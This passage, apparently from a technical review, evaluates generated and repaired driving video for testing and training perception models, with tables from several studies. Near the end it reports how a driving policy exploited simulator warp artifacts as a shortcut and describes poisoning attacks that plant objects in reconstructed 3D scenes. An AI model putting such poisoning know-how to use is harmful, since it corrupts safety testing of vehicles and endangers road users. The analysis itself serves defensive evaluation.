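The reference row, which Liang's group calls "Empirical Max", appears to be real video, because the same row in the human ratings has a 10, the score reserved for ground truth. The paper prints OpenDWM's mAP as 0.944, far above the reference. That value is missing a zero after the decimal point, because the published NDS of 0.2196 follows from the other published errors only if mAP is 0.0944.

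### Does appealing video cost 30 to 50% of accuracy?

Liang and colleagues claim that even visually appealing worlds may reduce detection or segmentation accuracy by 30–50%. Dividing each score by its reference gives these losses:

| Measure | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, NDS | 26% (DiST-4D) | 51% (OpenDWM) |
| Detection, mAP | 39% (DiST-4D) | 74% (OpenDWM) |
| Map | 13% (DiST-4D) | 55% (MagicDrive) |
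| Occupancy | 28% (DriveDreamer-2) | 38% (MagicDrive) |
| Tracking | 58% (DiST-4D) | 81% (OpenDWM) |

The claim is about right for NDS, but half of that score measures the quality of matched boxes. mAP, which reflects missed and false objects, falls by more than 45% for five of the six models. Tracking declines most. The tracker matched 4,027 of about 6,700 labelled boxes on real video, compared with 2,977 on DiST-4D's video and 1,615 on MagicDrive's.

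The word "appealing" has less support. Ten annotators rated the videos from 1 to 10, where a 3 means local artifacts such as ghosting and unstable motion. Average overall realism ranged from 2.1 for MagicDrive to 2.3 for DiST-4D. The table therefore shows how detectors perform on video that people found clearly unrealistic. It covers academic models but not OmniDreams or the Waymo World Model, so it doesn't establish how detectors would perform on the best current video.

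The boxes that matched were also worse. On NeRF renderings, FCOS3D's average box quality had fallen by only about 3 points. BEVFusion's average, calculated the same way, was 52.9 on the reference, 44.0 on DiST-4D and 34.5 on OpenDWM. The average heading error rose from 25 degrees on the reference to 30 on DiST-4D and 47 on DreamForge. World models seem to damage position and heading more than reconstruction does, which makes sense if the world models have no shared 3D scene. But the detectors differ, and a direct comparison would need the same detector on both kinds of image.

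The occupancy results also suggest that some predicted surfaces were present but at the wrong depth. DiST-4D scored 35% below the reference when a predicted surface had to be within 1 m of its true distance, and 25% below it when the tolerance was 4 m.

The two leading models, DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2, had an advantage because they receive real frames from the recording as input. Liang's group attributes their better depth and agreement between cameras to these frames. Some of what the detector recognised may therefore have come from the real frames. A simulation of an event that nobody filmed could include at most a real starting frame, so the other four models may be a better guide for such simulations.

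The Fréchet video distance (FVD) works like FID but compares video clips, and lower is better. It ranks five of the six generators in the same order as BEVFusion's NDS. The exception is OpenDWM, which has the second-best FVD but the worst NDS.

### Checking objects one at a time

OpenDWM's result shows why it helps to examine individual objects. Liang and colleagues report these average confidences for the classifier that judges each cut-out object:

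| Video | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 56.1% | 97.3% |
| OpenDWM | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| DiST-4D | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| DreamForge | 27.0% | 77.1% |
| MagicDrive | 26.2% | 49.5% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 24.2% | 55.7% |
| X-Scene | 24.0% | 55.4% |

OpenDWM generated the most recognisable vehicles, and raters also gave them the highest average score, 2.8 out of 10. So missing or malformed cars probably don't explain why it came last in detection. BEVFusion's matched boxes on OpenDWM's video were more than 1 m out of place on average, the largest error in the test. One explanation is that the cars look right in each image but are the wrong size or in the wrong position for their distance, or are inconsistent between cameras. Liang's group suggests that training on several datasets made OpenDWM's video less like nuScenes, and both explanations may be true.

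For pedestrians, the classifier's average confidence fell from 97% to between 49% and 77%. An average doesn't show how many pedestrians were unrecognisable, because 50% could mean that every figure is doubtful or that half are convincing and the rest are missing. The distribution of scores would help to distinguish these cases. Crops with a confidence near zero could go to a human viewer, who can easily tell a smeared figure from empty pavement. The check can't detect invented pedestrians, because they have no cuboid to crop.

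The classifier's scores also differ from the human ratings. DreamForge's pedestrians score far higher than the other models' on the classifier, but human raters gave them 2.35 out of 10, and all six models fell between 2.29 and 2.41. The raters watched video, so they could notice faults in motion, such as a figure sliding along the pavement with stiff legs, that may not show when the classifier is given one crop at a time.

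The published overall scores for this test match a weighting of 90% for vehicles and 10% for pedestrians. DreamForge's lead of more than 20 points on pedestrians therefore adds only about 2 points to its total, and OpenDWM still ranks first overall.

On MagicDrive's video, the mapping network lost 68% of its score on pedestrian crossings and 49% on lane dividers. This could also endanger pedestrians, because a planner may not slow down for someone waiting beside a crossing that the network missed.

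### Planners inside generated worlds

Liang and colleagues also had a pretrained planner drive on generated video, using five test sequences in Boston and Singapore. Its driving scored between 71% and 79% when its choices had no effect on the next frames. When its choices steered the car, it completed only 7% to 14% of the route, and the run usually ended because the car hit something or left the road. Only MagicDrive and DreamForge appear in both this test and the perception test.

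Liang's group concludes that synthetic data are still an inadequate substitute for real data in high-level control. The scores are poor, but the images may not be the only cause. The test has no closed-loop score on real video, because a recording can't react to the car. The planner might have crashed early with perfect images too. It also received frames of only 400 × 224 pixels, so a pedestrian 68 pixels tall in a frame 1,600 pixels wide would have been 17 pixels tall.

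### Repairing a flawed rendering

Generative repair begins with a reconstruction of a real street. Software renders the shifted view, including its smears and ghosts, and passes it to a diffusion model. The model starts from noise, or from an image with some noise added, and uses the flawed rendering as a guide. Starting with more noise removes more of the defects but also lets the model replace more details that were correct.

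RealityBridge, by Wu and colleagues, and SPVC, by Li and colleagues, clean the video frames and pass them straight to the detector. DriveX, by Yang and colleagues, and FreeSim, by Fan and colleagues, instead add the cleaned frames to the training images and refit the Gaussians. In DriveX, the detector then receives an ordinary rendering of the improved scene. This adds time during fitting but not afterwards. DriveX renders 34 frames per second, whereas SPVC takes about 250 seconds to repair 25 frames.

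A repair model normally learns from pairs of flawed and clean images of the same view, but clean photographs exist only along the recorded path. Developers therefore create flawed versions of those views. Fan and colleagues cut each Waymo recording into pieces of 20 frames, quickly fitted a scene to the first 16, and rendered the last four as flawed examples. They made more flawed examples by displacing Gaussians, which brought the total to about 1.5 million training pairs. Wu and colleagues also reconstructed a scene, rendered it from a shifted path, built a second reconstruction from those renderings, and rendered that one from the original path, where photographs are available.

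In DriveX, Yang and colleagues find damaged areas of the rendering instead of imitating the damage. They use the estimated depth to warp a recorded photograph into the new view and compare it with the rendering, patch by patch. Where the structural similarity falls below 0.65, DriveX masks the area as unreliable and the diffusion model fills it in. Yang's group found that the model doesn't strictly follow the mask, so repair can change a sign that the mask had marked as correct.

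### What detectors gain from repair

The DriveX experiments measure the effect on perception models directly. They use the same 18 Waymo sequences as the lateral-shift results for StreetGaussian, the method that DriveX builds on. A vehicle detector (Faster R-CNN) and a lane-marking network (TwinLiteNet) processed the images, and the labels were again real ones projected into the shifted view:

| Measure | Images | 1 m shift | 2 m shift | 3 m shift |
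|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (average precision) | Unrepaired | 0.592 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| | Repaired | 0.593 | 0.590 | 0.571 |
| Lane markings (overlap) | Unrepaired | 0.267 | 0.212 | 0.172 |
| | Repaired | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.270 |
| FID (lower is better) | Unrepaired | 51.9 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| | Repaired | 46.9 | 65.5 | 79.8 |

At 3 m, repair raised the lane score by 57% but barely changed the vehicle score, because that score had fallen little without repair. The lane score had fallen by a third between 1 m and 3 m, and repair removed most of that decline. The gain is probably real, because a lane marking drawn in the wrong place would not overlap its label. But it may not carry over to signs or distant pedestrians. Lanes are easier to guess because they usually continue in the same direction as the visible part.

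FID improved by 14% at 3 m while vehicle detection stayed flat. In a separate test of the mask, a large gain in image quality also made almost no difference to vehicle detection. When the diffusion model had to regenerate the whole image from sparse lidar points, FID was 102.7 and vehicle precision was 0.633. With the normal mask, FID improved to 74.3 but precision rose only to 0.639.

Vehicle precision was 0.617 after a single round of repair. Updating the repaired views every 3,000 steps raised it further, to 0.639, but fitting took 1.6 times as long. Later rounds start from better renderings than the first, which works from poor ones.

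Yang and colleagues also compared DriveX with other methods that use generative models. One measure was how well vehicle boxes in the shifted images overlap with the projected labels. At 3 m, DriveDreamer4D scored 0.340, ReconDreamer 0.539 and DriveX 0.567. DriveDreamer4D generates its new views from one reference frame before fitting begins, and Yang's group attributes invented content to this weak constraint. The DriveDreamer4D and ReconDreamer scores come from those methods' own papers, so the set-ups may differ slightly.

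For most other repair methods, the evidence stops at image quality. Difix3D+ (2025), which cleans each frame separately in a single denoising step, has become a standard comparison. Li and colleagues shifted the camera 4 m in eight nuScenes scenes and obtained these FID scores:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| OmniRe, unrepaired | 126.4 |
| Difix3D+ | 69.0 |
| SPVC | 45.8 |

Wu and colleagues compared RealityBridge with Fixer, an NVIDIA model based on Difix3D+, on renderings with matching photographs. RealityBridge had a PSNR of 25.5 dB and Fixer had 21.9 dB. Neither team scored a detector on the repaired frames. Li's group reports fewer collisions for planners retrained on repaired scenes, but that experiment tests the scenes as training data.

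The missing test for RealityBridge would be easy to run because Wu's group already has flawed renderings, repaired versions and matching photographs. Running one detector on all three would show whether repair increases agreement with detections on the photographs, both overall and for pedestrians.

### The true sign or a plausible one

Even a good detector score wouldn't show that repair had restored the real object. The DriveX test counts a repaired car as correct if it is in the right place, even if it is a different car. That may not matter much for collision avoidance, but it does for speed limit signs, because a different sign could show the wrong limit.

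Suppose a rendering has blurred a speed limit sign so badly that 30 and 80 look the same, and 70% of such signs in the training data read 30. A diffusion model that has learned these frequencies will repair the sign to a crisp 30 about 70% of the time, even where the real sign reads 80. A classifier might have given both numbers similar scores on the blurred sign, and the software could have treated the reading as uncertain. If the repair turns an 80 into a crisp 30, the classifier would probably return the wrong limit with high confidence. FID would still improve, because a crisp sign looks more like a photograph.

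A repair model can do better than guess a sign's digits if one of its inputs still shows them. SPVC receives a reference video as well as the damaged one, and DriveX starts each sideways camera movement from a recorded view. If the sign is legible in the reference video or recorded view, the model could copy it. SPVC's maps and boxes don't help with text because they contain only road layout and object positions. FreeSim's repair model receives the flawed rendering and, optionally, coloured lidar points, which are usually too sparse to preserve a digit. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that generation slightly changes detailed textures.

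FreeSim could also make an early mistake permanent, because it moves the camera outwards in steps. It shifts the camera by 0.5 m, repairs the views, refits the scene and repeats, so reaching a position 3 m away takes six rounds. Each round starts with only mild damage, which is easier to repair correctly. But if the first round produces a wrong digit, the next rendering will contain it, and nothing obvious would lead later rounds to correct it.

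Rendering can lose distant people entirely. A correctly placed box, like those in SPVC, at least indicates that someone should be there, but it doesn't specify the position of their legs or, unless the model also uses the box's heading, which way they are walking. SPVC's training pairs for damaged foreground objects consist of vehicles, so how well it repairs people is less certain.

RealityBridge uses pedestrian clips filmed from stationary vehicles and then degraded with blur, noise and compression. In Wu and colleagues' examples, leaving these clips out made people look worse, especially when their pose changed a lot or they were partly hidden. However, blur and compression usually leave some trace of every limb, while a rigid reconstruction can remove a foot altogether. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that distant regions sometimes changed shape, which is why they added the detector-based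 reward.

That reward averages box overlap only over objects detected in both the flawed and the repaired frame. If the repair deletes a pedestrian whom the detector had found, that person has no match and is left out of the average. The reward therefore may not discourage removing people, though it does discourage moving them. Counting an unmatched box as zero overlap would discourage removal too.

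Some evidence shows that repair brings images closer to the real scene overall. Li and colleagues ran SPVC, without retraining, on a benchmark from Han's group that includes real photographs taken away from the training path. PSNR rose from 17.0 to 19.7 dB and LPIPS fell from 0.43 to 0.30. These scores would probably not have improved so much if repair had replaced the street with a different plausible one. But both scores average over the whole frame, so a wrong digit would hardly affect them.

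A test on signs would answer the question more directly. Researchers could render held-out views that contain legible signs, repair the renderings, and run a classifier on the photograph, the rendering and the repaired image. The important result would be the number of signs that the classifier cannot read in the rendering but misreads after repair.

### Generation or reconstruction

The main argument for generation is that it can produce a complete image where the recording contains little information. FreeVS, for example, generates shifted views from projected lidar points and keeps no continuous 3D scene. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, its lane score was 0.278 at a 1 m shift and 0.272 at 3 m, while plain StreetGaussian's fell from 0.267 to 0.172. A reconstruction without repair may be unusable for a lane change or a swerve that no recorded car made.

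Generated video can look complete and still have inconsistent geometry. Liang and colleagues fitted Gaussian scenes to generated videos and moved the camera sideways. If the frames imply different positions for the same wall, no single scene fits them all. The scenes from MagicDrive and DreamForge filled with floaters, while those from OpenDWM and DiST-4D were much cleaner. So some generated video is consistent enough to reconstruct, but a tester has to check that it is.

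Reconstruction starts from real observations, so if a detector misses a pedestrian in a rendering near the recorded path, an engineer can check the original photograph to see whether the person was there and how they looked. Reconstruction errors also tend to be visible, as smears and holes, whereas a generator can make a clean image of the wrong thing. But renderings are less closely tied to the photographs the farther the viewpoint moves from the recorded path, and reconstruction can't produce an event that never happened.

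Reconstruction close to the path therefore seems the better choice for testing signs and pedestrians that a camera recorded, even with its blur. Repair is worth adding for larger shifts, where it substantially improves results on lane markings. Fully generated scenes are best kept for events that no recording contains, with a check that each important object is visible.

Detector results on repaired scenes would be easier to interpret if testers recorded which parts of each frame the diffusion model had changed. DriveX's reliability mask provides some of this information, but the model also alters areas outside the mask, so comparing the frame before and after repair would be safer. Missing a pedestrian the model had barely changed would then be stronger evidence of a fault in the detector than missing one the model had redrawn.

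## Training on flawed synthetic images

A flawed training image changes the detector's weights, so it can affect the output on every later image, including those from a real camera, whereas a flawed test image gives a misleading result only for that image. Flawed training images can cause errors in three ways. The label may not match what the generator drew, the detector may learn how a renderer draws cars instead of what real cars have in common, or an artifact may reveal the answer the model was supposed to work out from the scene.

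### Labels that no longer match the picture

The labels for generated video come from the layout, so they are wrong whenever the generator leaves out a labelled pedestrian or adds an unlabelled one. A detector trained on the video learns from both kinds of error, but they aren't equally harmful.

Suppose a share p of all image patches with a certain appearance have the label "pedestrian". With the standard log loss, the average loss for giving them the score s is

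L(s) = −p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s)

The expected loss is lowest when the score s for an appearance equals p, the share of cases in which that appearance had the label, so training pulls s towards p. If a generator draws bare pavement in place of 100 labelled pedestrians, and the training set has 100,000 similar patches of pavement, the best score for pavement rises only to about 0.001. But if it draws 100 clear figures without labels alongside 400 with labels, the best score for a clear figure falls from 1 to 0.8. Real pedestrians would then score lower too, and those that are harder to detect could drop below the threshold.

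Smears have the opposite effect. If 90% of upright smears have a pedestrian label, the detector learns to score them at about 0.9, and it may then report a post blurred by a real camera as a person. Many detectors use modified losses and none fits its data perfectly, so these numbers indicate only the direction of each effect.

A recent experiment on translating simulator video may show the effect of such mismatches. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralSRender*, present a video diffusion model that makes game-engine footage look real. It receives five maps that the engine computes for every frame: distance, surface orientation, base colour, metallicity and roughness. The team translated the same CARLA scenes in several ways and trained a detector (YOLOv8) and a segmentation network (SegFormer) on each version. They then tested both on real photographs, using nuImages for detection and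 Cityscapes for segmentation:

| Training images | Detection (AP) | Detection (AP50) | Segmentation (mean overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CARLA frames | 16.7 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Translated, distance map only | 14.7 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Translated, edges only | 17.1 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Translated, base colour only | 18.8 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Translated, all five maps | 19.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 |

AP50 accepts a box that overlaps the labelled one by at least 0.5, while AP, as usually defined, averages over stricter limits as well.

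Translation guided only by the distance map made the detector 12% worse than no translation. Lu's group says that this map has difficulty representing near and far regions together and that the resulting images often contain semantic errors. For example, if 256 brightness levels cover 100 m evenly, each level spans about 0.4 m, so a person standing half a metre in front of a hedge differs from it by roughly one level. A scale based on inverse distance gives more detail nearby, but then a car 60 m away and a wall 80 m away differ by only about 2% of the range from 5 to 100 m. In either case, the map barely distinguishes the object from its background, so the generator may not draw it, but the label remains.

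AP and AP50 both fell by 12%, so the loss probably came from missed and false detections. If the generator had mainly shifted or resized objects, AP should have fallen further than AP50, because it requires closer overlap. Missed and false detections also fit a training set where some labelled objects were unrecognisable.

Segmentation improved by 15% on the same distance-only video. Losing a distant car affects few of the pixels a segmentation network classifies, while more realistic roads and buildings affect many. For a detector, that car counts as one object, just like a nearby car. This explanation would be easy to test by retraining YOLOv8 on the distance-only video after removing the labels of objects that a human viewer can't recognise. A recovered score would show that those labels had caused the drop.

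Some mismatches between images and their labels would not show up in a 2D test. When Lu and colleagues trained their generator on synthetic and real video in a single stage, it sometimes drew the front of a car where the rear should have been. The 2D box still fits such a car, but a 3D detector would learn a heading that is wrong by 180 degrees.

### Learning the renderer's look

Raw CARLA frames gave the worst segmentation result in the table, even though their labels are exact. Correct labels don't stop a network from relying on features that exist only in the engine, such as noise-free paint or unnaturally clean edges. If those features separate cars from background throughout the training set, the loss does not favor features that also work on a real road.

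Missing camera effects were an early suspect. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, added five of them to synthetic images: colour fringes from the lens, blur, changes in exposure, sensor noise and a colour cast. They trained Faster R-CNN on two sets of images, Virtual KITTI and frames from the game Grand Theft Auto (GTA), and measured its average precision for cars on real KITTI photographs:

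| Training images | Virtual KITTI | GTA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,975, plain | 54.60 | 46.83 |
| 2,975, with camera effects | 61.88 | 51.24 |
| About 21,000, plain | 58.25 | 49.80 |
| About 21,000, with camera effects | 62.52 | 55.85 |

Each set with camera effects contained the original images plus one altered copy of each, so the network processed twice as many images in the same ten passes through the data. This extra training may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain why 2,975 images and their altered copies beat 21,000 unaltered ones, since the smaller set involved far less training.

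The most useful effect depended on the renderer. On the small Virtual KITTI set, colour fringes alone gave 6.5 of the 7.3 points gained. On GTA, blur helped most, by 2.3 points. For comparison, Carlson and colleagues also tested simple random noise on the full sets. It lowered the Virtual KITTI score by 1.3 points and raised the GTA score by 2.2. A correction that works for one renderer may therefore do nothing for another, or cause harm.

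The choice of scenes also mattered. GTA looks more realistic than Virtual KITTI, but training on it gave lower scores in every row. Carlson and colleagues attribute this mainly to Virtual KITTI's similarity to KITTI in layout and image features. So a less realistic engine can produce a better training set if its streets resemble the test streets.

NeuralSRender's full translation changes textures, materials and lighting as well as camera effects. It raised detection AP from 16.7 to 19.4 and segmentation overlap from 32.4 to 40.8. Lu and colleagues' results show that translation improves a purely synthetic training set. However, they don't report how the same networks perform when trained on real photographs, so it is unclear how much of the simulation-to-real gap translation closes or whether the video would help a developer who already has real data.

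### Artifacts that give away the answer

One example of this problem comes from comma.ai's driving policies, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. A policy trained only to imitate recorded driving has few examples of recovering from mistakes, because the human drivers mostly stayed near the middle of the lane. So comma.ai trains its policies in simulation, where software can move the virtual car half a metre to the left and teach the policy to return to the human driver's path.

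comma.ai's early simulator made the shifted view by warping the recorded photograph as if everything in it lay flat on the road. The warp was zero on the recorded path and grew with distance from it. If the car is a distance d from that path, the correct answer is to move back by d, and the amount of warping also reveals d. A policy can therefore do well in simulation by measuring the warp, without locating the lane at all. On a real road the camera image is never warped, so such a policy keeps outputting a path straight ahead even when the car is half a metre off course.

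A later version of comma.ai's simulator estimated each pixel's depth and moved it to where the shifted camera would see it. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) reports that artifacts still correlated with the size of the shift, and that the policy exploited them. comma.ai's companion post of the same name calls this "cheating or shortcut learning" and attributes the artifacts to wrong depths, software filling in hidden areas, and reflections and lighting at night. comma.ai typically kept shifts below 4 m to limit the artifacts, but a policy can still infer the correct action from smaller artifacts if their size varies with the shift.

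The company's remedy limits the information that reaches the policy. In the early version, a vision network learned from unwarped recordings to reduce each image to a short list of features, with a penalty for keeping unneeded information. Engineers then froze that network and trained only the policy in the simulator. Goff and colleagues use a limit of about 700 bits, roughly the information in one line of plain text. The features should therefore mostly describe the road and the traffic, although some traces of the artifacts may remain.

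comma.ai shipped policies from the depth-based simulator to customers, starting with steering in openpilot 0.8.15, and moved to a learned world model in version 0.10. World models could leak the answer too, for example through slight blur that increases away from the recorded path. Developers could check by training a small network to estimate the sideways shift from patches of sky alone. The sky looks almost the same from half a metre to the side, so if the estimates were accurate, artifacts would be the likely reason.

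A detector can learn a similar shortcut from pasted objects. Suppose a developer inserts 500 pedestrians into photographs, each with a faint halo, and nothing else in the training set has one. In those images, a halo always means a pedestrian, so the detector can find all 500 without using their shape. On the road there are no halos, and what it learned from them is useless. Pasting 500 litter bins with the same halo would reduce the share of halos that mark a pedestrian to one half, which would force the detector to look at the object itself. More generally, an artifact gives nothing away if

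P(label | artifact) = P(label)

An attacker who poisons training images does the reverse, by deliberately creating a link between a pattern and a label.

### Do the gains survive equal training time?

Synthetic images that cause none of these problems may still add little to a large set of real ones. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies overstated the benefit. Those studies usually trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as many epochs as the real-only detector they compared it with, so the extra training alone could have raised its score.

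Zeng's group therefore also trained the real-only detector for twice as long, on 28,130 samples from nuScenes. All scores are on a scale up to 100:

| Training data | Training length | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | Single | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| Real and Panacea | Double | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Double | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 | 50.6 |

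Panacea and SubjectDrive seem to add 2.6 and 3.6 points of mAP over a model trained on real data, but they score 1.3 and 0.3 points below one trained on real data for twice as long. On this evidence, the longer training accounted for the whole gain.

The comparison also lists DriveDreamer and MagicDrive, at 35.8 and 35.4 mAP, but these figures probably come from a different detector. The average quality of their matched boxes, again calculated from NDS and mAP, is about 44, compared with 61 to 63 for the double-length rows above. A fifth method, WoVoGen, has scores only for cars, trucks and buses. The evidence against earlier synthetic data therefore comes mainly from two methods.

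Zeng and colleagues propose a system called Dream4Drive instead. It takes a real clip from all six cameras, places a 3D model of an object in the scene, and uses a video generator to redraw the frames with the object included. The group made 420 new samples from seven scenes, ten object categories and six frames of each resulting video. At double length and low resolution, these added 0.3 points over real data alone. In a separate test at higher resolution, using other sets of scenes changed mAP by up to 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.3 is barely larger than ordinary variation.

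### Extra objects or better rendering

The results at higher resolution help to separate the effect of adding objects from the effect of drawing them well. Zeng and colleagues compared real data with two kinds of insertion. In the simple kind, software projects the 3D model straight into the photograph, without shadows or reflections. In the full kind, the generator redraws the frame:

| Training data | mAP, single length | mAP, double | mAP, triple |
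|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 36.1 | 42.2 | 43.1 |
| Real and simple insertion | 40.1 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| Real and full Dream4Drive | 40.7 | 43.6 | 44.5 |

At the single training length, simple insertion provided 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having the extra objects. When training ran three times as long, insertion added nothing, while redrawing added 1.4 points. The detector may have learned the look of pasted objects better during the longer training, which would cancel the benefit of having them. But the differences are small, and Zeng's group reports just one detector trained only on real images at each length.

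For pedestrians, the full method raised average precision by 4.6 points with single-length training, 0.4 with double-length training and 1.3 with triple-length training. Doubling the training length on real data alone raised it by 7.1 points. A developer with a briefly trained detector would therefore gain more from training it longer than from adding these synthetic samples.

Redrawing also seems to make the labels slightly less accurate. At double length, the detector's average heading error was 21.5 degrees with simple insertion and 22.6 with the full method, compared with 24.8 with real data only. The order was the same at triple length, but not at single length. Zeng and colleagues suggest that objects added by simple insertion match the direction of their labelled boxes exactly. The generator may turn or reshape objects slightly when it adds realistic light and shadow.

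Dream4Drive's own images still differ from real ones in ways that affect detectors. The group used it to regenerate the nuScenes validation set, then tested a detector trained on real images. The detector's mAP fell by about a third, from 36.1 to 24.4, even though the generated video had a better FID than video from the other generators compared. The group emphasises that the detector kept 82% of its NDS, the more forgiving of the two scores.

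When Zeng's group increased the number of scenes with inserted objects from 7 to 35, mAP at single length fell from 40.7 to 39.7. They suggest that unusual scenes diluted the ordinary ones. The detector may also have learned more of the generator's look from the additional generated images, which would produce the same decline. Training on 35 scenes with simple insertion would help distinguish these explanations, since those frames contain unusual objects but no generated backgrounds.

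### Training on defects deliberately

Synthetic images can also prepare a detector for testing in simulation. Lindström and colleagues fine-tuned their models, continuing the training of finished networks for a few more passes, on flawed images so that the models would respond to renderings more as they do to photographs. Each photograph and its flawed version have the same labels, so the network can't infer the labels from the defects.

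The team rendered 110 training scenes with NeuRAD, which produced 26,478 images, or 15.7% of the training set. During fine-tuning, each of these sometimes replaced its photograph. Rendering more scenes would have been expensive, so the team also trained a translation network on the pairs of photographs and renderings. It learned to add NeRF-like defects to any photograph, and the team applied it to all 750 training scenes. In the table, each cell gives mAP on photographs and then on renderings:

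| Fine-tuning images | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | MapTRv2, usual split | MapTRv2, separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 32.2 / 13.5 | 38.6 / 20.2 | 38.4 / 29.1 | 64.5 / 54.0 | 26.6 / 23.2 |
| Noise, blur, colour and resolution changes | 32.5 / 13.5 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 38.9 / 31.0 | 65.1 / 55.2 | 26.5 / 23.8 |
| Some NeRF renderings | 31.2 / 23.5 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 38.5 / 31.7 | 64.9 / 56.0 | 26.9 / 24.6 |
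| Imitated NeRF defects | 32.5 / 24.5 | 31.4 / 26.1 | 37.5 / 33.0 | 62.5 / 56.8 | 25.2 / 24.3 |

FCOS3D gained 10 points on renderings and lost 1 on photographs when its training data included NeRF images. Training on images with imitated defects, which are much easier to make, gave slightly better results on both. PETR also improved a lot on renderings, but it lost 3.5 points on photographs with NeRF images and 7.2 with imitated defects. BEVFormer had less room to improve, and training on NeRF images did not lower its score on photographs.

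Detection agreement also rose, from 46.3 to 58.7 for FCOS3D and from 55.4 to 70.7 for PETR with NeRF images. But training can't restore a pedestrian whose pixels the renderer has lost, and even after fine-tuning, FCOS3D scored about a quarter lower on renderings than on photographs.

Some of the losses on photographs may be unrelated to the defects. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, differed between runs. PETR's photographs-only run used a rate of 10⁻⁸, which barely changes a network, while its other runs used a rate 2,000 times higher. PETR also lost more performance on photographs when retrained with ordinary noise and blur than when retrained with NeRF images. A run on plain photographs at the higher rate would show how much of the loss came from the retraining itself.

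Rendering can also supply viewpoints that real recordings lack. Lindström's group rotated the virtual cameras by 5 to 180 degrees and added the resulting images to the training data for MapTRv2. On real images from areas outside the training data, mAP rose from 26.6 to 27.5. NeRF images without rotation raised it to 26.9, so the new angles account for about 0.6 points, a small difference for a single run. The renderings didn't reduce the network's performance on real roads and may have improved it.

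The gain on rotated renderings was much larger, with mAP rising from 5.2 to 17.3 at 90 degrees. But FID worsened from 54 to 127 between 0 and 90 degrees, so the strength of the defects might reveal to the network how far the cameras have turned, much as the warp did in comma.ai's simulator. However, the team saw no obvious decline in quality at larger angles, and FID also responds to unusual views. Testing on real photographs from turned cameras would show whether the network had learned to interpret the road from new angles or was partly relying on the artifacts.

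### The tuned detector and the deployed one

If engineers fine-tune a detector for simulation but leave the original in the car, they test a network that the car doesn't use. Suppose the original misses people blurred by motion at dusk. Training on images of smeared pedestrians may fix this weakness in the tuned copy, which would then pass a simulated test that the original should fail. The tuned copy may also have new weaknesses, and engineers could waste time on failures that the deployed detector doesn't have.

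Similar scores on photographs, such as FCOS3D's 32.2 before fine-tuning on imitated defects and 32.5 after, don't rule this out. The published agreement figures don't either, because they compare each tuned detector's output on renderings with its own output on photographs. To validate a simulation, engineers should compare the tuned detector's boxes on the renderings with the deployed detector's boxes on the photographs. If these agree more closely than the deployed detector's own boxes on the renderings and photographs do, the tuned copy is the better stand-in on renderings. This comparison needs no new images or labels.

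Deploying the tuned detector avoids the problem, as long as it performs as well on the road as the untuned one. For BEVFormer with NeRF images, the change on photographs was +0.1 points, so the objection is much weaker. For PETR, a loss of at least 3.5 points would be hard to justify just to make simulation easier. The company would also have to check the detector again whenever it changed its renderer, because a network tuned on NeuRAD's defects may perform poorly on those of a Gaussian or generative method.

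The scores on photographs also don't cover the conditions in which a loss might matter most. Lindström and colleagues fine-tuned on renderings of dry daytime scenes and evaluated on photographs taken in the same conditions. A detector could keep its daytime score but get worse at finding pedestrians at night or in heavy rain. Before deploying a tuned version, a company would need to test it on real recordings of those conditions and score pedestrians separately.

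## Attacks that reach the detector through a reconstructed scene

Rendering defects are usually accidental and may not affect the detector, but an attacker can search for the change that shifts its scores most and put it into the scene. Everyone who later renders the scene gets the altered images, including engineers who have never dealt with the attacker.

The attacker's options depend mainly on which part of the process they can reach:

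| What the attacker changes | Who might be able to | Main obstacle | How researchers have mostly measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs used to fit a scene | A supplier of recordings or datasets | Other photographs contradict the change | Classifiers, image similarity |
| Images given to a one-pass network | The same suppliers | The network may respond unpredictably | Image similarity |
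| The finished scene file | Anyone who republishes it | Hiding the change from people who inspect the scene | Detectors |

Image similarity shows only that the picture changed, not that a detector would miss anything.

### One altered photograph

Fitting a scene to many photographs gives some protection against tampering. Suppose N photographs show the same patch of wall with brightness b, and an attacker brightens the patch by δ in one of them. If the fitted colour is the same from every direction, minimising squared error gives the patch a brightness of

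b + δ/N

With 35 photographs and δ = 0.35, the patch is only 0.01 too bright. Minimising absolute error, which is part of the usual 3DGS loss, would tend to remove the effect of the one photograph that differs from the rest entirely.

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *StealthAttack*, measured this protection by pasting an object into one photograph of each of seven scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the object appeared clearly from that camera position (a PSNR above 25 dB) and the other views lost no more than 3 dB. None of the seven attacks succeeded. Renderings of the attacked scenes resembled the pasted object no more than renderings of untouched scenes did, with a PSNR of 13.2 dB for both.

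The full attack also plants extra Gaussians in the rough point cloud from which fitting starts, in places that few other cameras cover. This raised the count to six scenes out of seven. Adding noise to the other photographs during fitting, which weakens the agreement between them, raised it to seven but lowered the quality of the other views from 29.4 to 27.8 dB. Both steps need more access, since someone who only supplies photographs would normally control neither the starting point cloud nor the fitting process.

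The planted object mainly affected views within five degrees of the chosen one. Its PSNR also depended heavily on coverage by other cameras. On one dataset, it was 29.9 dB from the viewpoints that other cameras covered least and 17.5 dB from those they covered most. Ke and colleagues measured only image similarity, so it is unknown how often a detector would have reported the object.

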